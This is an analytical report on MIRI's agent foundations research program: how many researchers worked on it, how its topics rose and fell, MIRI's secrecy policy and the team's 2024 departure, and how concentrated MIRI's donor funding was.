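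A looser list would include people who took part without holding such a position. MIRI's reviews name five visitors from 2014 who aren't already counted, and nine outside co-authors on papers about its research problems, such as Jan Leike and the decision theorist Ben Levinstein. Adding them brings the total to 39. Both totals are too low, since they leave out anyone who worked only in private and many who posted only on forums. Still, the number of people who have ever held a position in agent foundations is probably a few dozen, and very unlikely to be in the hundreds.

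### The 2025 figure, and what can be said about 2026

The rows of *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* add up to 629 full-time equivalents in technical AI safety. That includes 25 at organizations that McAleese marks as closed in 2024: 10 at MIRI, 10 at the Future of Humanity Institute and 5 in a New York University group. CORAL, Dovetail and Orthogonal together account for 8 of the remaining 604, so agent foundations had 1.3% of the technical workforce.

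With ARC and Conitzer's group, the broad count comes to 20, or 3.3%. The Effective Altruism Forum copy of *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* gives 620 active full-time equivalents instead of 604. Using that figure lowers the broad share to 3.2% and leaves the narrow share at 1.3%, so the choice of denominator matters less than the other problems with these estimates.

A broader count would also include Softmax's 3 and the 5 each at ACS and PIBBSS, two groups that McAleese calls "interdisciplinary". The total would then be 33, or 5.5%. This is better read as an upper bound, because some of the work at these three groups is probably not theory about agency.

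The more serious omission is the former MIRI team, whose members dropped out of McAleese's table because they left "to continue their work as independent researchers", in the words of MIRI's newsletter. Adding only Demski to both the count and the total gives 9 out of 605, or 1.5%, and adding a full team of ten gives 18 out of 614, or 2.9%. The same correction puts the broad share between 3.5% and 4.9%.

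The true number seems more likely to be near the lower end of the narrow range. The upper end would require all ten members of the team to have kept working without an institute to pay them, and ten was only a rough figure. But the counts also leave out forum contributors who work a few hours a week, and the broad count leaves out John Wentworth.

Any figure for 2026 has to be a projection. McAleese fits an annual growth rate of 21% to technical AI safety, which would take that field from 604 people to about 731. If agent foundations stayed at 9 to 18 people, its share would be between 1.2% and 2.4%. To keep its 2025 share, it would have needed two to four new researchers in the year. Dovetail by itself may have added three between 2024 and 2025, so the projection for agent foundations could easily be too low. It could also be too high if even one of the groups has closed.

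### Decision theory, logical uncertainty and embedded agency

The figures below estimate how many people worked on each subject, based on the publications listed in MIRI's reviews for 2015 and 2018 and its update for 2020. Each named author counts once per subject. People who worked on two subjects appear in both rows, so adding the rows together would count them twice.

| Subject | 2015 | 2018 | 2020 |
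|---|---|---|---|
| Decision theory | 9 | 4 | 1–3 |
| Logical uncertainty | 12 | 4 | 3 |
| Embedded agency as a whole | At least 19 | 8–12 | 5 |

These are counts of authors, many of whom worked far less than full time. Twelve people published work on logical uncertainty in 2015, when MIRI had between three and six researchers in total. Several of the twelve were outsiders who contributed to a single paper. The counts are useful for comparing years but would be misleading as a measure of the workforce.

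Work on logical uncertainty probably peaked between late 2015 and September 2016. Garrabrant's group had first split the problem into two parts. One was to make probabilities consistent with known logical relations, so that the probabilities of two claims that exclude each other never add up to more than 1. The other was to make them consistent with observed patterns, such as how often each digit turns up in π. MIRI had a separate algorithm for each part in 2015, and the two seemed incompatible. Logical induction then handled both parts at once. MIRI rated its progress on logical uncertainty as "sizable" in both 2015 and 2016, and gave none of its other problems that rating. It is natural for people to leave a subject once its most obvious question has been answered.

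By 2018 the nearest category in MIRI's scheme was "embedded world-models", which covers how a small agent can model a large world. Garrabrant had predicted "modest" progress there and scored the published results as "limited". The score may reflect a real loss of interest, but it covers only what MIRI chose to publish.

Decision theory had the most authors in 2015, but work on it could have peaked as late as 2017. MIRI held a workshop on it for staff and long-time collaborators in late summer 2016 (MIRI 2016), and said in December 2017 that its recent research had "focused heavily on open problems in decision theory". Demski, one of the main contributors, turned towards questions about learning at the end of 2018, though one of his highlights for 2020 was still what he called a "large-ish decision theory result". The count for 2020 ranges from one to three people, depending on whether it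 includes work on infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy and Appel also apply to decision problems.

Researchers on embedded agency are hard to count because MIRI introduced the term only in 2018, for problems it had already been studying. The figure of 19 for 2015 therefore includes everyone who published on logical uncertainty, decision theory, or whether an agent can trust a smarter successor. By this measure, more people published on embedded agency before it had a name than after. The higher figure for 2018 includes Hubinger and three outside collaborators, who wrote about machine learning systems that develop goals of their own. Demski and Garrabrant treat this as part of the subject, but the lower figure is more suitable for readers interested only in the older kind of mathematics.

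Secrecy could account for part of the fall after 2015, since nondisclosure would remove MIRI's staff from the later columns. But outsiders disappear too, which nondisclosure would not explain. In 2020 everyone on the list was on MIRI's staff or had worked for it as an associate or contractor. This suggests that fewer people outside MIRI's payroll were working on its research problems, or at least that MIRI was no longer listing them.

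### The rest of the field grew much faster

McAleese estimated about 300 full-time equivalents in technical AI safety in 2022 and about 600 in 2025. The 2022 figure includes an "Other" row that has no counterpart in 2025, and without it the growth would be faster, from roughly 200 to 604. But the 2025 dataset includes organizations he had missed in 2022, so a doubling in three years is a reasonable summary.

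McAleese's table lists 17 full-time equivalents in agent foundations in 2022, 18 in 2023 and 8 in 2025, a fall of more than half while the field as a whole doubled. The table exaggerates the fall, because Dovetail almost certainly had fewer than five full-time equivalents in 2022 and some of MIRI's former researchers were still working in the area in 2025. With those corrections, the total may have stayed about the same.

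Agent foundations' share of the field fell either way. MIRI's 10 people and CORAL's 2 would have been 4% of the 300 people in 2022, compared with 1.5% to 2.9% in 2025. MIRI's six researchers at the end of 2015 were at least a fifth of the people then doing research on existential risk from AI, if Daniel, the reader who remembered the field in that year, was right that there were at most 30.

Agent foundations never had enough researchers for their departure to change the totals much, so this was not an exodus. New people came into AI safety to do other work. The three largest categories in McAleese's data are miscellaneous technical research (most of it experimental), the safety of language models, and interpretability, which tries to work out what is happening inside neural networks. He puts Anthropic at 40 full-time equivalents and the UK's AI Security Institute at 50. Each figure is more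 than twice the highest estimate of the number of people working on agent foundations.

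## How far the work depended on MIRI

Until 2024 MIRI probably employed more agent foundations researchers than any other organization. It also chose problems for the field, gave people somewhere to publish and argue, and trained newcomers, though not all to the same degree. The problems and the people it had trained remained after it stopped paying researchers in June 2024.

### Who paid the researchers

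McAleese's table of AI safety organizations gives a simple measure of MIRI's share of the jobs, in full-time equivalents (FTEs).

| Period | MIRI | All agent foundations groups | MIRI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013–2016 | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| 2017–2021 | 10 | 12 | 83% |
| 2022 | 10 | 17 | 59% |
| 2023 | 10 | 18 | 56% |
| 2025 | 0 | 8 | 0% |

McAleese treats each organization's size as constant, which distorts some of these shares more than others. It doesn't affect the shares before 2017, because MIRI is the only organization in the category and would have 100% whatever its size. But that early figure leaves out people who weren't on any group's staff. Counting MIRI's part-time associates of 2015 alongside its six researchers would reduce the staff's share to between 67% and 80%. MIRI was paying the associates too, though, so it was still supporting nearly everyone for at least part of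 their time.

The assumption matters more from 2017. MIRI's four to nine staff in 2018, compared with CORAL's two, made up 67% to 82% of the total. This may understate MIRI's role, since Kosoy was also a MIRI associate. The ranges for 2023 are so wide that MIRI's share could have been anywhere from 27% to 77%.

The constant size also makes MIRI's share fall from more than half to nothing in one step. The timing of that step is correct, since it matches when MIRI stopped employing the team, but it could hide an earlier decline, because anyone who left or changed subject in 2021 would still be among McAleese's ten in 2023.

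### Who chose the problems

Soares and Fallenstein wrote the original list of problems in 2014. In 2017 Garrabrant, also on MIRI's staff, sorted an expanded version into four categories, according to MIRI's *2017 in Review* (2018). These are the four branches of embedded agency that he and Demski later described in their survey. So for most of the field's history, someone looking for the open problems would have read a list written by MIRI employees.

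MIRI was also selective about whom it hired. Soares (2018) wrote that it had previously known how to speed up its research only with "a (relatively atypical) breed of mathematician". It had looked for people whose research taste (their sense of which questions were worth asking) was extremely close to its own. This is understandable in a subject with few experiments to show that a question was a bad one, but it meant that people who disagreed with MIRI about what mattered were unlikely to get one of the few jobs.

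Ideas still came from elsewhere. MIRI's assessment of its progress for 2017 included two pieces of work by Kosoy, who was developing her own agenda. One adapted the methods of *Logical Induction* to ordinary sequence prediction, which means forecasting the next item in a series, with no logic involved. By the end of 2018 Demski was moving towards her approach, so the influence ran in both directions.

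Subsystem alignment, the category concerned with parts of an agent working against each other, also had mixed origins. MIRI traced its interest in the topic to essays by Yudkowsky, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano, who was at OpenAI by 2018. Agent foundations depended on MIRI for its starting list, but much less for later additions.

### Where people published and argued

In 2014 the field got its own website, the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum. *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* lists the launch among MIRI's highlights for that year and describes the forum as a place for AI alignment researchers to collaborate. MIRI (2017) pointed readers to new posts in its newsletter, such as "Futarchy Fix" and a discussion of "Cooperative Oracles".

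The forum let researchers share problems and proposed solutions quickly. In 2017, for example, Garrabrant wrote a post naming "the converse Lawvere problem", after a theorem by the mathematician William Lawvere. The problem is, roughly, whether there can be a collection of agents rich enough that every smooth way of responding to agents belongs to some agent in the collection. This matters for agents that have to reason about one another. By December MIRI (2017) was advertising a forum post that proposed a solution, and it later counted a solved version of the problem among its main results of the year. A journal would have taken far longer to publish either post, and might have rejected them.

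The field became less dependent on MIRI when the Alignment Forum replaced the older site in 2018. The old forum was for MIRI's kind of research, while the new one covers technical AI safety in general. Agent foundations no longer had its own forum, but the new one had many other users and would survive if MIRI lost interest. When Demski left MIRI in 2024, he planned to write more on the Alignment Forum and on LessWrong, a general discussion site that Yudkowsky had founded, and he could do so without MIRI's help.

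Academic venues also accepted some results. In 2017 MIRI presented papers at TARK, a conference on the theory of rationality and knowledge, and at a workshop on formal epistemology, the mathematical study of belief. But Soares complained that no venue in AI would take a paper whose main point was that its authors had become less confused about something. He thought such insights usually sound obvious once stated, which makes them hard to present as impressive results. If he was right, researchers needed the forums for their early ideas even when journals and conferences would accept the finished theorems.

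### How people learned the subject

No university offered a degree in agent foundations, and most of the people MIRI hired had already learned the subject by working with the institute. When MIRI announced Fallenstein and Soares as new staff in 2014, it mentioned that Fallenstein had attended four of its workshops. Soares had worked through much of MIRI's list of recommended courses before attending a workshop in December 2013, where he impressed the organizers.

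Later recruits had also worked with MIRI before they joined its staff. Garrabrant and Demski visited in 2014 and were associates in 2015. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen had been an associate and had worked on *Logical Induction*. Sam Eisenstat came from Google, but MIRI noted that he had already worked with it on several results, including "Asymptotic Decision Theory".

Apart from Yudkowsky, nine members of MIRI's staff are known to have done agent foundations research, and at least six of them had worked or studied with MIRI before it hired them. The record doesn't show whether MIRI taught them the subject or only found people who would have learned it anyway and gave them a reason to visit Berkeley. Either way, a newcomer who wanted a job in the field before about 2017 had little choice but to get to know MIRI.

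### The departures of 2017

MIRI withdrew people or attention from its research several times. The first time, this hurt its machine learning agenda more than agent foundations. Patrick LaVictoire and Jessica Taylor, who had both worked on machine learning, had left by the time of MIRI's *July 2017 Newsletter* (2017), and Andrew Critch was on leave.

MIRI later explained that it had found the machine learning problems "less obviously tractable" than its other agendas, and that the researchers had moved on to other projects on good terms. It didn't make clear whether the agenda shrank because its researchers left or they left because it was going badly. The agenda was supposed to take up half of MIRI's research time, but it lost most of its people within a year. It could shrink that quickly because it had only about three people to begin with.

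Agent foundations had more people at the end of the year than at the beginning. The newsletter that reported the two departures also announced four new full-time researchers: Eisenstat, Benson-Tilsen, Demski and Marcello Herreshoff. The first three went on to publish on agent foundations. The field lost some experience, since LaVictoire and Taylor had both worked on it before 2016.

### The 2017 research push and the decision to keep results private

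The next withdrawal was less visible. In 2017 MIRI began a research push that took attention away from agent foundations. According to Soares, it grew out of ideas that he, Fallenstein and Yudkowsky had come up with separately. These three had been MIRI's entire research staff when it published the agent foundations agenda. They planned to build software to test their intuitions about how a mind could work, and eventually to find a replacement for the methods behind modern machine learning that would be easier to understand and control.

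Soares described the new work as "quite contiguous" with agent foundations, and he thought that anyone bored by logical induction would be bored by it too. But he believed that good engineers from many backgrounds could contribute to it, whereas the older research needed a rare kind of mathematician. MIRI therefore had a reason to focus its recruiting on the new work, regardless of how promising it thought each line of research was.

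Research on embedded agency continued alongside the push, and MIRI's own ratings suggest it didn't suffer much at first. On a scale from 1 to 5, MIRI rated its public progress on decision theory in 2017 a 3, the same as in the two years before. It rated progress on how an agent can trust a successor or helper a 4, although it had predicted a 1. Only the category that includes logical uncertainty fell sharply, from 5 to 2, as MIRI had predicted at the start of the year. MIRI was rating its own work, so the exact scores don't mean much, but they would probably have been lower if agent foundations had collapsed when the founders' attention moved elsewhere.

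Under MIRI's "nondisclosed-by-default" policy of November 2018, staff would keep results inside the organization unless they explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit for safety. MIRI had been moving towards this policy since early 2017.

Soares mainly argued that nobody can tell in advance which theoretical insights will also make AI more powerful. He compared interval arithmetic with probability theory. Interval arithmetic calculates with upper and lower bounds to show how large an error might be. It makes computers more reliable but no faster, and publishing a similar insight about AI would be safe. Probability theory was central to how people discovered machine learning, and a similar insight could help someone build dangerous AI sooner. A researcher who has just had an idea may not know for ten years which kind it is.

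Soares also thought secrecy would make researchers more productive. Some of them, including him, had noticed that they avoided whole areas of thought because they hadn't checked whether the ideas were safe to share. When MIRI held closed retreats, people reported that they could think more freely. Soares added that half-formed ideas were of little use to outsiders anyway. Michael Faraday's notebooks on electricity, he said, helped most scientists only after James Clerk Maxwell had turned them into a few equations.

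Soares admitted that the policy would have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to attract and judge new researchers, get useful comments from visitors, show donors what they were paying for, and collaborate with outsiders who cared about the same problems. He said he would try to make up for the harm to recruitment but expected MIRI to bear most of the other drawbacks in full. The drawbacks were especially serious for a field that depended on MIRI, because no other group was doing what MIRI did. Outsiders could not learn about the work from a rival, as they often can with a large university department.

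One example of how this could affect research is the original agenda's problem about tiling agents, which can modify themselves without losing their goals. Soares mentioned in 2018 that he had stumbled on a solution to the original version of the problem while working mainly on the push. He wrote that a paper would be out soon, "Or, at least, eventually", since he wasn't spending much time on papers. Knowing how he did it would have helped anyone outside MIRI who was trying to solve the same problem.

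Demski gave a very different assessment in 2024. His years at MIRI had left him somewhat burned out on highly secretive work, and he believed that secrecy slowed research significantly because it removed the feedback that public work gets. He also never understood how a secret success was supposed to help anyone. There had always been an idea at MIRI that "something would happen" if the staff found something good enough, but it was unclear to him what that would be.

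Soares and Demski disagree about whether researchers gain more from thinking without an audience than they lose from having no critics. Both relied mainly on their own and their colleagues' impressions, and MIRI never compared an open team with a closed one. Demski's view seems more plausible for agent foundations. The converse Lawvere problem went from a named puzzle to a proposed solution in a few months on a public forum, and Kosoy's work, which Demski came to find very useful, was also public. Soares's argument is stronger for the push, whose insights might have led more directly to working software.

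### What failed in 2020

Soares was describing the 2017 push when he said in December 2020 that a project had "largely failed". Readers could easily take his remark as MIRI's verdict on agent foundations, partly because he said the project had sought new and practical "foundations" for AI that people could align, without relying on gradient descent. Gradient descent is the method by which today's neural networks learn, through many small adjustments that reduce their errors. In its *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020), MIRI likewise said it was scaling back the research directions it had described in 2018, because they had produced less concrete progress than it expected.

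MIRI was still pleased with agent foundations at the time. MIRI (2020) named two pieces of work in the area, infra-Bayesianism and Garrabrant's Cartesian Frames, as its most interesting public research of the year. Cartesian Frames describes an agent by listing the choices it could make, the states its environment could be in, and the world that results from each combination. In 2021 Garrabrant followed this with Finite Factored Sets, a new approach to working out what causes what.

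The failure of the push freed MIRI's founders and part of its budget, but the founders didn't return to agent foundations. In 2021 and 2022 MIRI gave both programmes what it called "smaller-scale support" while it looked for a more promising plan. MIRI said that it "didn't put any effort into trying to expand the team" working on agent foundations, which stayed the same size in this period. MIRI (2024) cited its "scaled-back alignment research ambitions" of those years as one reason it hadn't needed to raise more money.

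Nobody on the team had to leave because of this, so it was not a closure. It still mattered because AI safety was growing quickly and the field's largest employer had decided not to grow with it. Anyone hoping to enter agent foundations in 2021 would have needed to look outside MIRI, and CORAL was the only other group of its kind in McAleese's table.

### The closure of June 2024

When MIRI announced its new priorities in January 2024, it also said it was "continuing our alignment research programs and expanding the research team". The agent foundations team was leaving less than six months later.

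According to MIRI, Soares and Yudkowsky had set up and "sponsored" the team, but had since become pessimistic that its kind of research would produce significant results in time, because AI was improving too quickly. Most of MIRI's researchers answered a poll in the autumn of 2023 about when AI would match humans across a wide range of tasks, and their median estimate was nine years. Theory that needed decades would be too late unless governments first slowed AI down. Soares and Yudkowsky also doubted that people could solve the problem at all. They thought humanity should first find ways to make people more intelligent, and then let those people work on it.

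Lisa Thiergart, MIRI's research manager, disagreed with the new priorities in a note to the January announcement. She believed research was MIRI's real strength in the longer run, and suggested using its experience with agent foundations to develop theory that could support safety standards.

MIRI's leaders considered keeping the team, either with a different focus or as an independent group under MIRI's fiscal sponsorship. As sponsor, MIRI would have provided the legal structure, and the team would have relied on money that donors had set aside for it. MIRI already had a similar arrangement with AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI. The leaders decided that "parting ways made the most sense", but they didn't explain why sponsorship was unsuitable. Separation had some advantages for the researchers, who would no longer answer to leaders who had lost hope in their work and could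 ask for money from donors who disliked MIRI's campaign to halt AI development.

MIRI wrote that the team was leaving to continue its work as independent researchers, while Demski wrote that MIRI had "eliminated the Agent Foundations research team". The two accounts agree more than their wording suggests, because MIRI also said that its senior leaders had made the decision after weighing the options. But MIRI's gentler description makes the change sound easier than it was. An "independent researcher" may have a grant or no income at all, and Demski had no income about a month after leaving.

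The field also lost research time to the decision before it took effect. Demski spent much of the first half of 2024 dealing with the process that led to it and, later, applying for grants and jobs. If his colleagues did the same, the team's output would have begun to fall months before June.

### Where the researchers went

The table below follows the ten people who did agent foundations research on MIRI's staff.

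| Researcher | Joined the staff | Later work |
|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Founder | Helped start the 2017 push; argued publicly for a halt to advanced AI from 2023 |
| Nate Soares | April 2014 | Became executive director in 2015; helped start the 2017 push; became president in 2023 |
| Benya Fallenstein | April 2014 | Helped start the 2017 push |
| Patrick LaVictoire | March 2015 | Turned partly to machine learning in 2016; left by July 2017 |
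| Jessica Taylor | August 2015 | Turned to machine learning in 2016; left by July 2017 |
| Andrew Critch | September 2015 | Went on leave by July 2017; published on Löb's theorem in 2019 |
| Scott Garrabrant | December 2015 | Left in June 2024, intending to work independently |
| Sam Eisenstat | Spring 2017 | Published on agent foundations in 2018 |
| Abram Demski | 2017 | Left in June 2024; still in the field in 2025 |
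| Tsvi Benson-Tilsen | June 2017 | Published on agent foundations in 2018 |

People who left the agenda sometimes kept working on its problems. A count that dropped Critch in 2017 would miss his 2019 paper, which extends Löb's theorem to reasoners with limited resources. He used the result to show when programs that can read each other's code will cooperate, a question that goes back to the original agenda. MIRI announced the paper belatedly, in December 2020.

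Demski's later work is the easiest to trace. People inside and outside MIRI told him to keep doing roughly what he had been doing, and he decided to make tiling agents his main programme. He saw it as part of the broader question of when one intelligence can trust another. The answer could help an AI design a successor that is still safe, and help people judge whether to trust an AI smarter than they are. He also planned to open some of his research calls to the public, which would have been difficult under MIRI's secrecy policy. A survey of AI safety research in 2025 still listed him under tiling agents, so he had continued for at least a year.

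MIRI's newsletter is evidence only of what Garrabrant intended to do. He already counts as a lasting researcher, since he had been on the staff for more than eight years. What he did next affects the size of the field in 2026, but not whether MIRI could keep people in it.

It is less clear who else was on the team at the end. MIRI's *Our Team*, in a copy from December 2024, still lists Garrabrant, Demski, Eisenstat, Benson-Tilsen and Fallenstein as full-time research staff, six months after the team had left. It also describes Demski as still completing a doctorate that he had expected to finish before he joined. MIRI had evidently updated the entries for its leaders but not those for its researchers. The page is good evidence of who worked at MIRI around 2017, but it can't be used to count researchers in 2024.

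The team's supporters set up the Agent Foundations Field Network (AFFINE) as a new home for it and applied for money on behalf of several former members. AFFINE received only small amounts, and the researchers mostly continued to apply for funding separately. Some of MIRI's researchers stayed in the field, but no other organization replaced MIRI as an employer.

MIRI's two longest-serving associates had other places to work. MIRI describes Stuart Armstrong as a cofounder of Aligned AI, a small company that McAleese lists under general technical research rather than agent foundations. Kosoy leads CORAL and has pursued her own agenda throughout. She was probably less affected by MIRI's decisions than anyone else who had a position there.

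### Was it one organization's project?

The strongest evidence that agent foundations was MIRI's project is that 19 of the 25 people known to have held positions in the field (76%) held one at MIRI. All eight people known to have published on the field's original problems in 2018 worked for MIRI in some capacity, as did all five in 2020.

These figures exaggerate MIRI's role, because most of the names come from its own annual reviews. MIRI had no reason to list a researcher in another country who had never contacted it. A few isolated researchers could easily be missing from other sources too, but a group as large as MIRI would probably have left some trace in places such as the forums, McAleese's dataset or the 2025 survey.

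*A Genealogy of AI Safety* (2026), a dataset of 323 events from 2005 to June 2026, records few agent foundations events after 2021, and the last is MIRI's change of direction in 2024. Its separate count of preprints shows that people were still publishing on the subject. The events are mostly things like foundings, grants and major publications, so a researcher who quietly posts theorems will not appear. The dataset also seems to leave out some foundings, since McAleese dates Dovetail to 2022 and Orthogonal to 2023. The scarcity of later events is therefore better evidence that the field had few institutions than that work on it ended with MIRI's involvement.

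The main evidence against dependence on MIRI is that the work continued after MIRI stopped supporting it. CORAL, Dovetail and Orthogonal had eight FTEs between them in 2025, none employed by MIRI, and Demski also carried on. This shows that the field could survive without MIRI's funding by 2024, but not that it had never needed MIRI. CORAL and Dovetail did not exist in 2015, and if MIRI had closed then, the associates would have had to continue in their spare time or find someone else to pay them.

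Many of the outsiders had also come through MIRI. If each of the eight FTEs in 2025 was one person, adding Demski makes nine people in the field, and at least two of them (22%), Demski and Kosoy, had held positions at MIRI. If MIRI's team really had ten members and all of them kept working in the field, the figure would be 11 out of 18, or 61%. Neither figure includes people at Dovetail or Orthogonal who first learned the subject at a MIRI workshop or in a MIRIx group, so the true share could be higher.

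Work on some of the problems certainly didn't depend on MIRI. Philosophers had argued about Newcomb's problem for three decades before MIRI existed, and Vincent Conitzer's group studies related problems at a university. Without MIRI, academics would probably have continued to study decision theory and logical uncertainty, but in separate departments and for reasons other than AI safety. It is much harder to find anyone else who, in 2014, was likely to combine them into one research programme for that purpose and pay people to work on it full time.

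## How concentrated the funding was

Until 2024, MIRI's donors paid for much of the field. MIRI's *Top Contributors*, last updated on 30 April 2026, gives the number of contributors in the institute's history as 4,813. But three of them gave about 63% of what MIRI received from 2013 to 2024: an anonymous investor in the cryptocurrency Ethereum, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, and Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin.

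### MIRI's largest donors

MIRI lists about 180 donors who gave at least $5,000 and were willing to be named. Together they gave about $40 million, 70% of which came from the five largest donors. The table shows those five and the anonymous investor, whom MIRI does not list.

| Donor | Total given | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous Ethereum investor | $16.6 million | $1.0 million in 2017 or 2018, $15.6 million in 2021 |
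| Open Philanthropy | $15.9 million | From 2016, mostly by 2020 |
| Vitalik Buterin | $5.4 million | About $1.0 million before 2021, $4.4 million in 2021 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | $3.4 million | From 2019, nearly half of it to match gifts made in 2025 |
| Jaan Tallinn, a developer of Skype | $1.6 million | Unknown |
| Thiel Foundation | $1.6 million | Peter Thiel began giving in the winter of 2005–2006 |

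MIRI includes "matching funds leveraged" in its recent donors' totals, so if a fund matched an individual's gift, the same dollar could appear twice, once under each name. The totals are good enough for ranking the donors but may not be exact.

MIRI's pages confirm both of the anonymous investor's gifts but give different dates for the first. In *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021), MIRI announced the $15.6 million gift and said the same person had given $1.01 million in 2017. But in a 2018 newsletter, MIRI thanked "Anonymous Ethereum Investor #2" for $1.02 million, and its *Transparency and Financials* page attributes the 2018 and 2021 gifts to one person and a 2017 gift to another. The donor's total is about $16.6 million either way.

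### Open Philanthropy's grants

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, mostly gives away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, through their foundation, Good Ventures. It first gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016, followed by $3.75 million in 2017 and, in 2020, $7.7 million spread over two years, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*.

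Open Philanthropy made another large grant in 2019. EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* gives a total of over $14.7 million from Open Philanthropy by July 2022. The grants of 2016, 2017 and 2020 come to $11.95 million, and a small 2018 grant for retraining people who wanted to change careers adds $150,000. If there were no other grants, the 2019 grant was about $2.6 million.

Open Philanthropy's 2020 grant to MIRI was about $7.7 million over two years. MIRI spent $7.7 million in 2020, so the grant paid for roughly half of its work.

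MIRI lists $15.9 million from Open Philanthropy, $1.2 million more than the total for July 2022. Some of the difference may be money for AI Impacts, the project MIRI sponsored. MIRI was holding $416,870 for it at the end of 2023. Either way, Open Philanthropy seems to have given MIRI much less after 2020 than before.

### The cryptocurrency gifts of 2021

The anonymous investor's second gift was 3,001 MKR tokens, which give their owners a vote in running MakerDAO, a project that issues a digital currency designed to keep a steady value. MIRI sold the tokens for $15,592,829. The donor allowed it to spend at most $2.5 million of this a year from 2021 to 2024, and the remaining $5.6 million from 2025.

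Buterin's gift of 1,050 ether (Ethereum's currency), worth $4,378,159, arrived on 12 May 2021. MIRI called it a surprise and announced both donations the next day. Together they came to about $20 million, more than MIRI had received from all its donors in the previous three years.

Contributions to MIRI then fell to $1.6 million in 2022, $1.2 million in 2023 and $0.6 million in 2024, while its spending stayed between $5.3 million and $6.9 million a year. It covered most of that spending with money it had received by the end of 2021.

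### What share came from the largest sources

Funder concentration is the share of all money that came from the largest one, two or three independent sources. The totals below are the contributions MIRI reported in its tax filings, which the news organization ProPublica has collected in *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*. Two of the large gifts need adjusting before they can be compared with these totals.

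Open Philanthropy granted MIRI $7.7 million in 2020, but MIRI reported only $7.63 million in total contributions that year, so it must have recorded part of the grant later. The calculation here counts half of the grant, $3.85 million, in 2020 and half in 2021.

The other is the anonymous gift, which MIRI seems to have recorded at more than the sale price. MIRI reported contributions of $25,771,321 for 2021, but a schedule in its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2025) gives only $5,307,865 because it leaves out "unusual grants". The difference is $20,463,456, and subtracting Buterin's gift leaves $16,085,297 for the anonymous gift. MIRI's *Independent Auditors Report for 2024* (2025) supports this figure. At the end of 2024, MIRI held $6,085,297 that it was not yet allowed to spend, which is exactly $16,085,297 minus four annual instalments of $2.5 million. MIRI evidently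 valued the tokens when it received them and sold them after the price had dropped a little.

| Period | All contributions | Largest source | Two largest | Three largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013–2016 | $6.43 million | 8–25% | At most 51% | At most 63% |
| 2017–2020 | $23.54 million | 44% | 48% | 53% |
| 2021–2024 | $29.17 million | 55% | 70% | 83% |

Open Philanthropy's $500,000 is the only contribution from 2013–2016 whose amount and date are both known. It was 8% of the total, so the largest source gave at least that share. The upper limits assume that three donors gave everything they ever gave to MIRI within these four years: $1.63 million from Tallinn, $1.63 million from the Thiel Foundation and $0.77 million from Jed McCaleb, who developed the Ripple and Stellar currency exchange systems. That can't be true of Thiel, who had been giving since the winter of 2005–2006, so the real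 shares were probably well below these limits.

Open Philanthropy's grants for 2017–2020 add up to $14.2 million, or $10.35 million without the half of the 2020 grant that belongs to 2021. The $10.35 million is 44% of $23.54 million. Buterin's earlier gifts of $1.03 million and the anonymous investor's $1.02 million each add about four percentage points.

The anonymous gift made up $16.09 million, or 55%, of the $29.17 million in funding for 2021–2024. Adding Buterin's $4.38 million brings the share to 70%, and adding the second half of Open Philanthropy's grant brings it to 83%.

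Part of the rise between the last two periods depends on when Open Philanthropy's 2020 grant is counted. If all of it is counted in 2020, the three largest sources gave 69% of the funding in 2017–2020 and between 70% and 76% in 2021–2024. The rest of the rise comes from two gifts that reached MIRI within a few weeks or months of each other. The last period also looks less concentrated when measured by spending. The anonymous donor allowed MIRI to spend $10 million by the end of 2024, equal to 39% of the $25.5 million MIRI spent in those four years.

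In its tax return for 2024, MIRI put its "public support" at 66.13% for the five years from 2020. This figure is a poor measure of how many people MIRI depended on. It is used to distinguish public charities from private foundations, and MIRI needed only a third to pass. The calculation leaves out the two gifts of 2021, which were 56% of all contributions in those years. For other donors, it subtracts only the part of their giving above 2% of total support, or about $361,000, and it subtracts nothing for gifts from other publicly supported organizations, so large gifts can still count as public support.

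### Why two names may be one source

The table of shares treats every donor as independent of the others, which is too generous in several cases.

Tallinn is the most important of these. He has been the main funder of SFF, and he also gave money to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a charity that has given MIRI $1.1 million. MIRI lists Tallinn, SFF and BERI separately and doesn't show how much of the two organizations' money came from him. His total contribution to MIRI is therefore between $1.6 million, if none of it did, and $6.1 million, if all of it did. The higher figure would make him, rather than Buterin, MIRI's third-largest source. His total is probably closer to that figure, because he has been SFF's main funder.

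Counting Tallinn, BERI and SFF as one source raises the share of MIRI's 2017–2020 contributions that came from its three largest sources from 53% to as much as 64%. Tallinn himself gave $1.6 million in that period and BERI gave $1.1 million. SFF had given nearly $0.9 million by July 2022, so the combined total for 2017–2020 is at most $3.6 million, or 15% of MIRI's contributions.

About $1.46 million of Open Philanthropy's $7.7 million grant to MIRI in 2020 reportedly came from Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX. That would make him one of MIRI's ten largest donors, though he isn't on the list. Counting Delo as a separate source, with half his money in each of the grant's two years, lowers Open Philanthropy's share in 2017–2020 from 44% to 41%.

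Delo and Moskovitz count as two sources if the worry is that a donor might go bankrupt, since one could lose his money while the other kept his. They look more like one source if the worry is that a funder might change its mind about MIRI, because Delo gave through Open Philanthropy and presumably relied on its judgement. The second worry seems more relevant to agent foundations, whose supporters have to persuade donors that the research is worth doing.

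MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports a $10 million gift from Moskovitz himself, separate from Open Philanthropy's grants. Together they total $25.9 million, which makes his fortune the largest source of funding in MIRI's history, ahead of the anonymous investor.

Some donors had other ties to MIRI. Edwin Evans and Blake Borgeson, who have given $1.15 million between them, both sit on its board. Several researchers also gave money, including Patrick LaVictoire ($117,199) and Sam Eisenstat ($12,356). These donations aren't evidence that outsiders had judged the research worthwhile.

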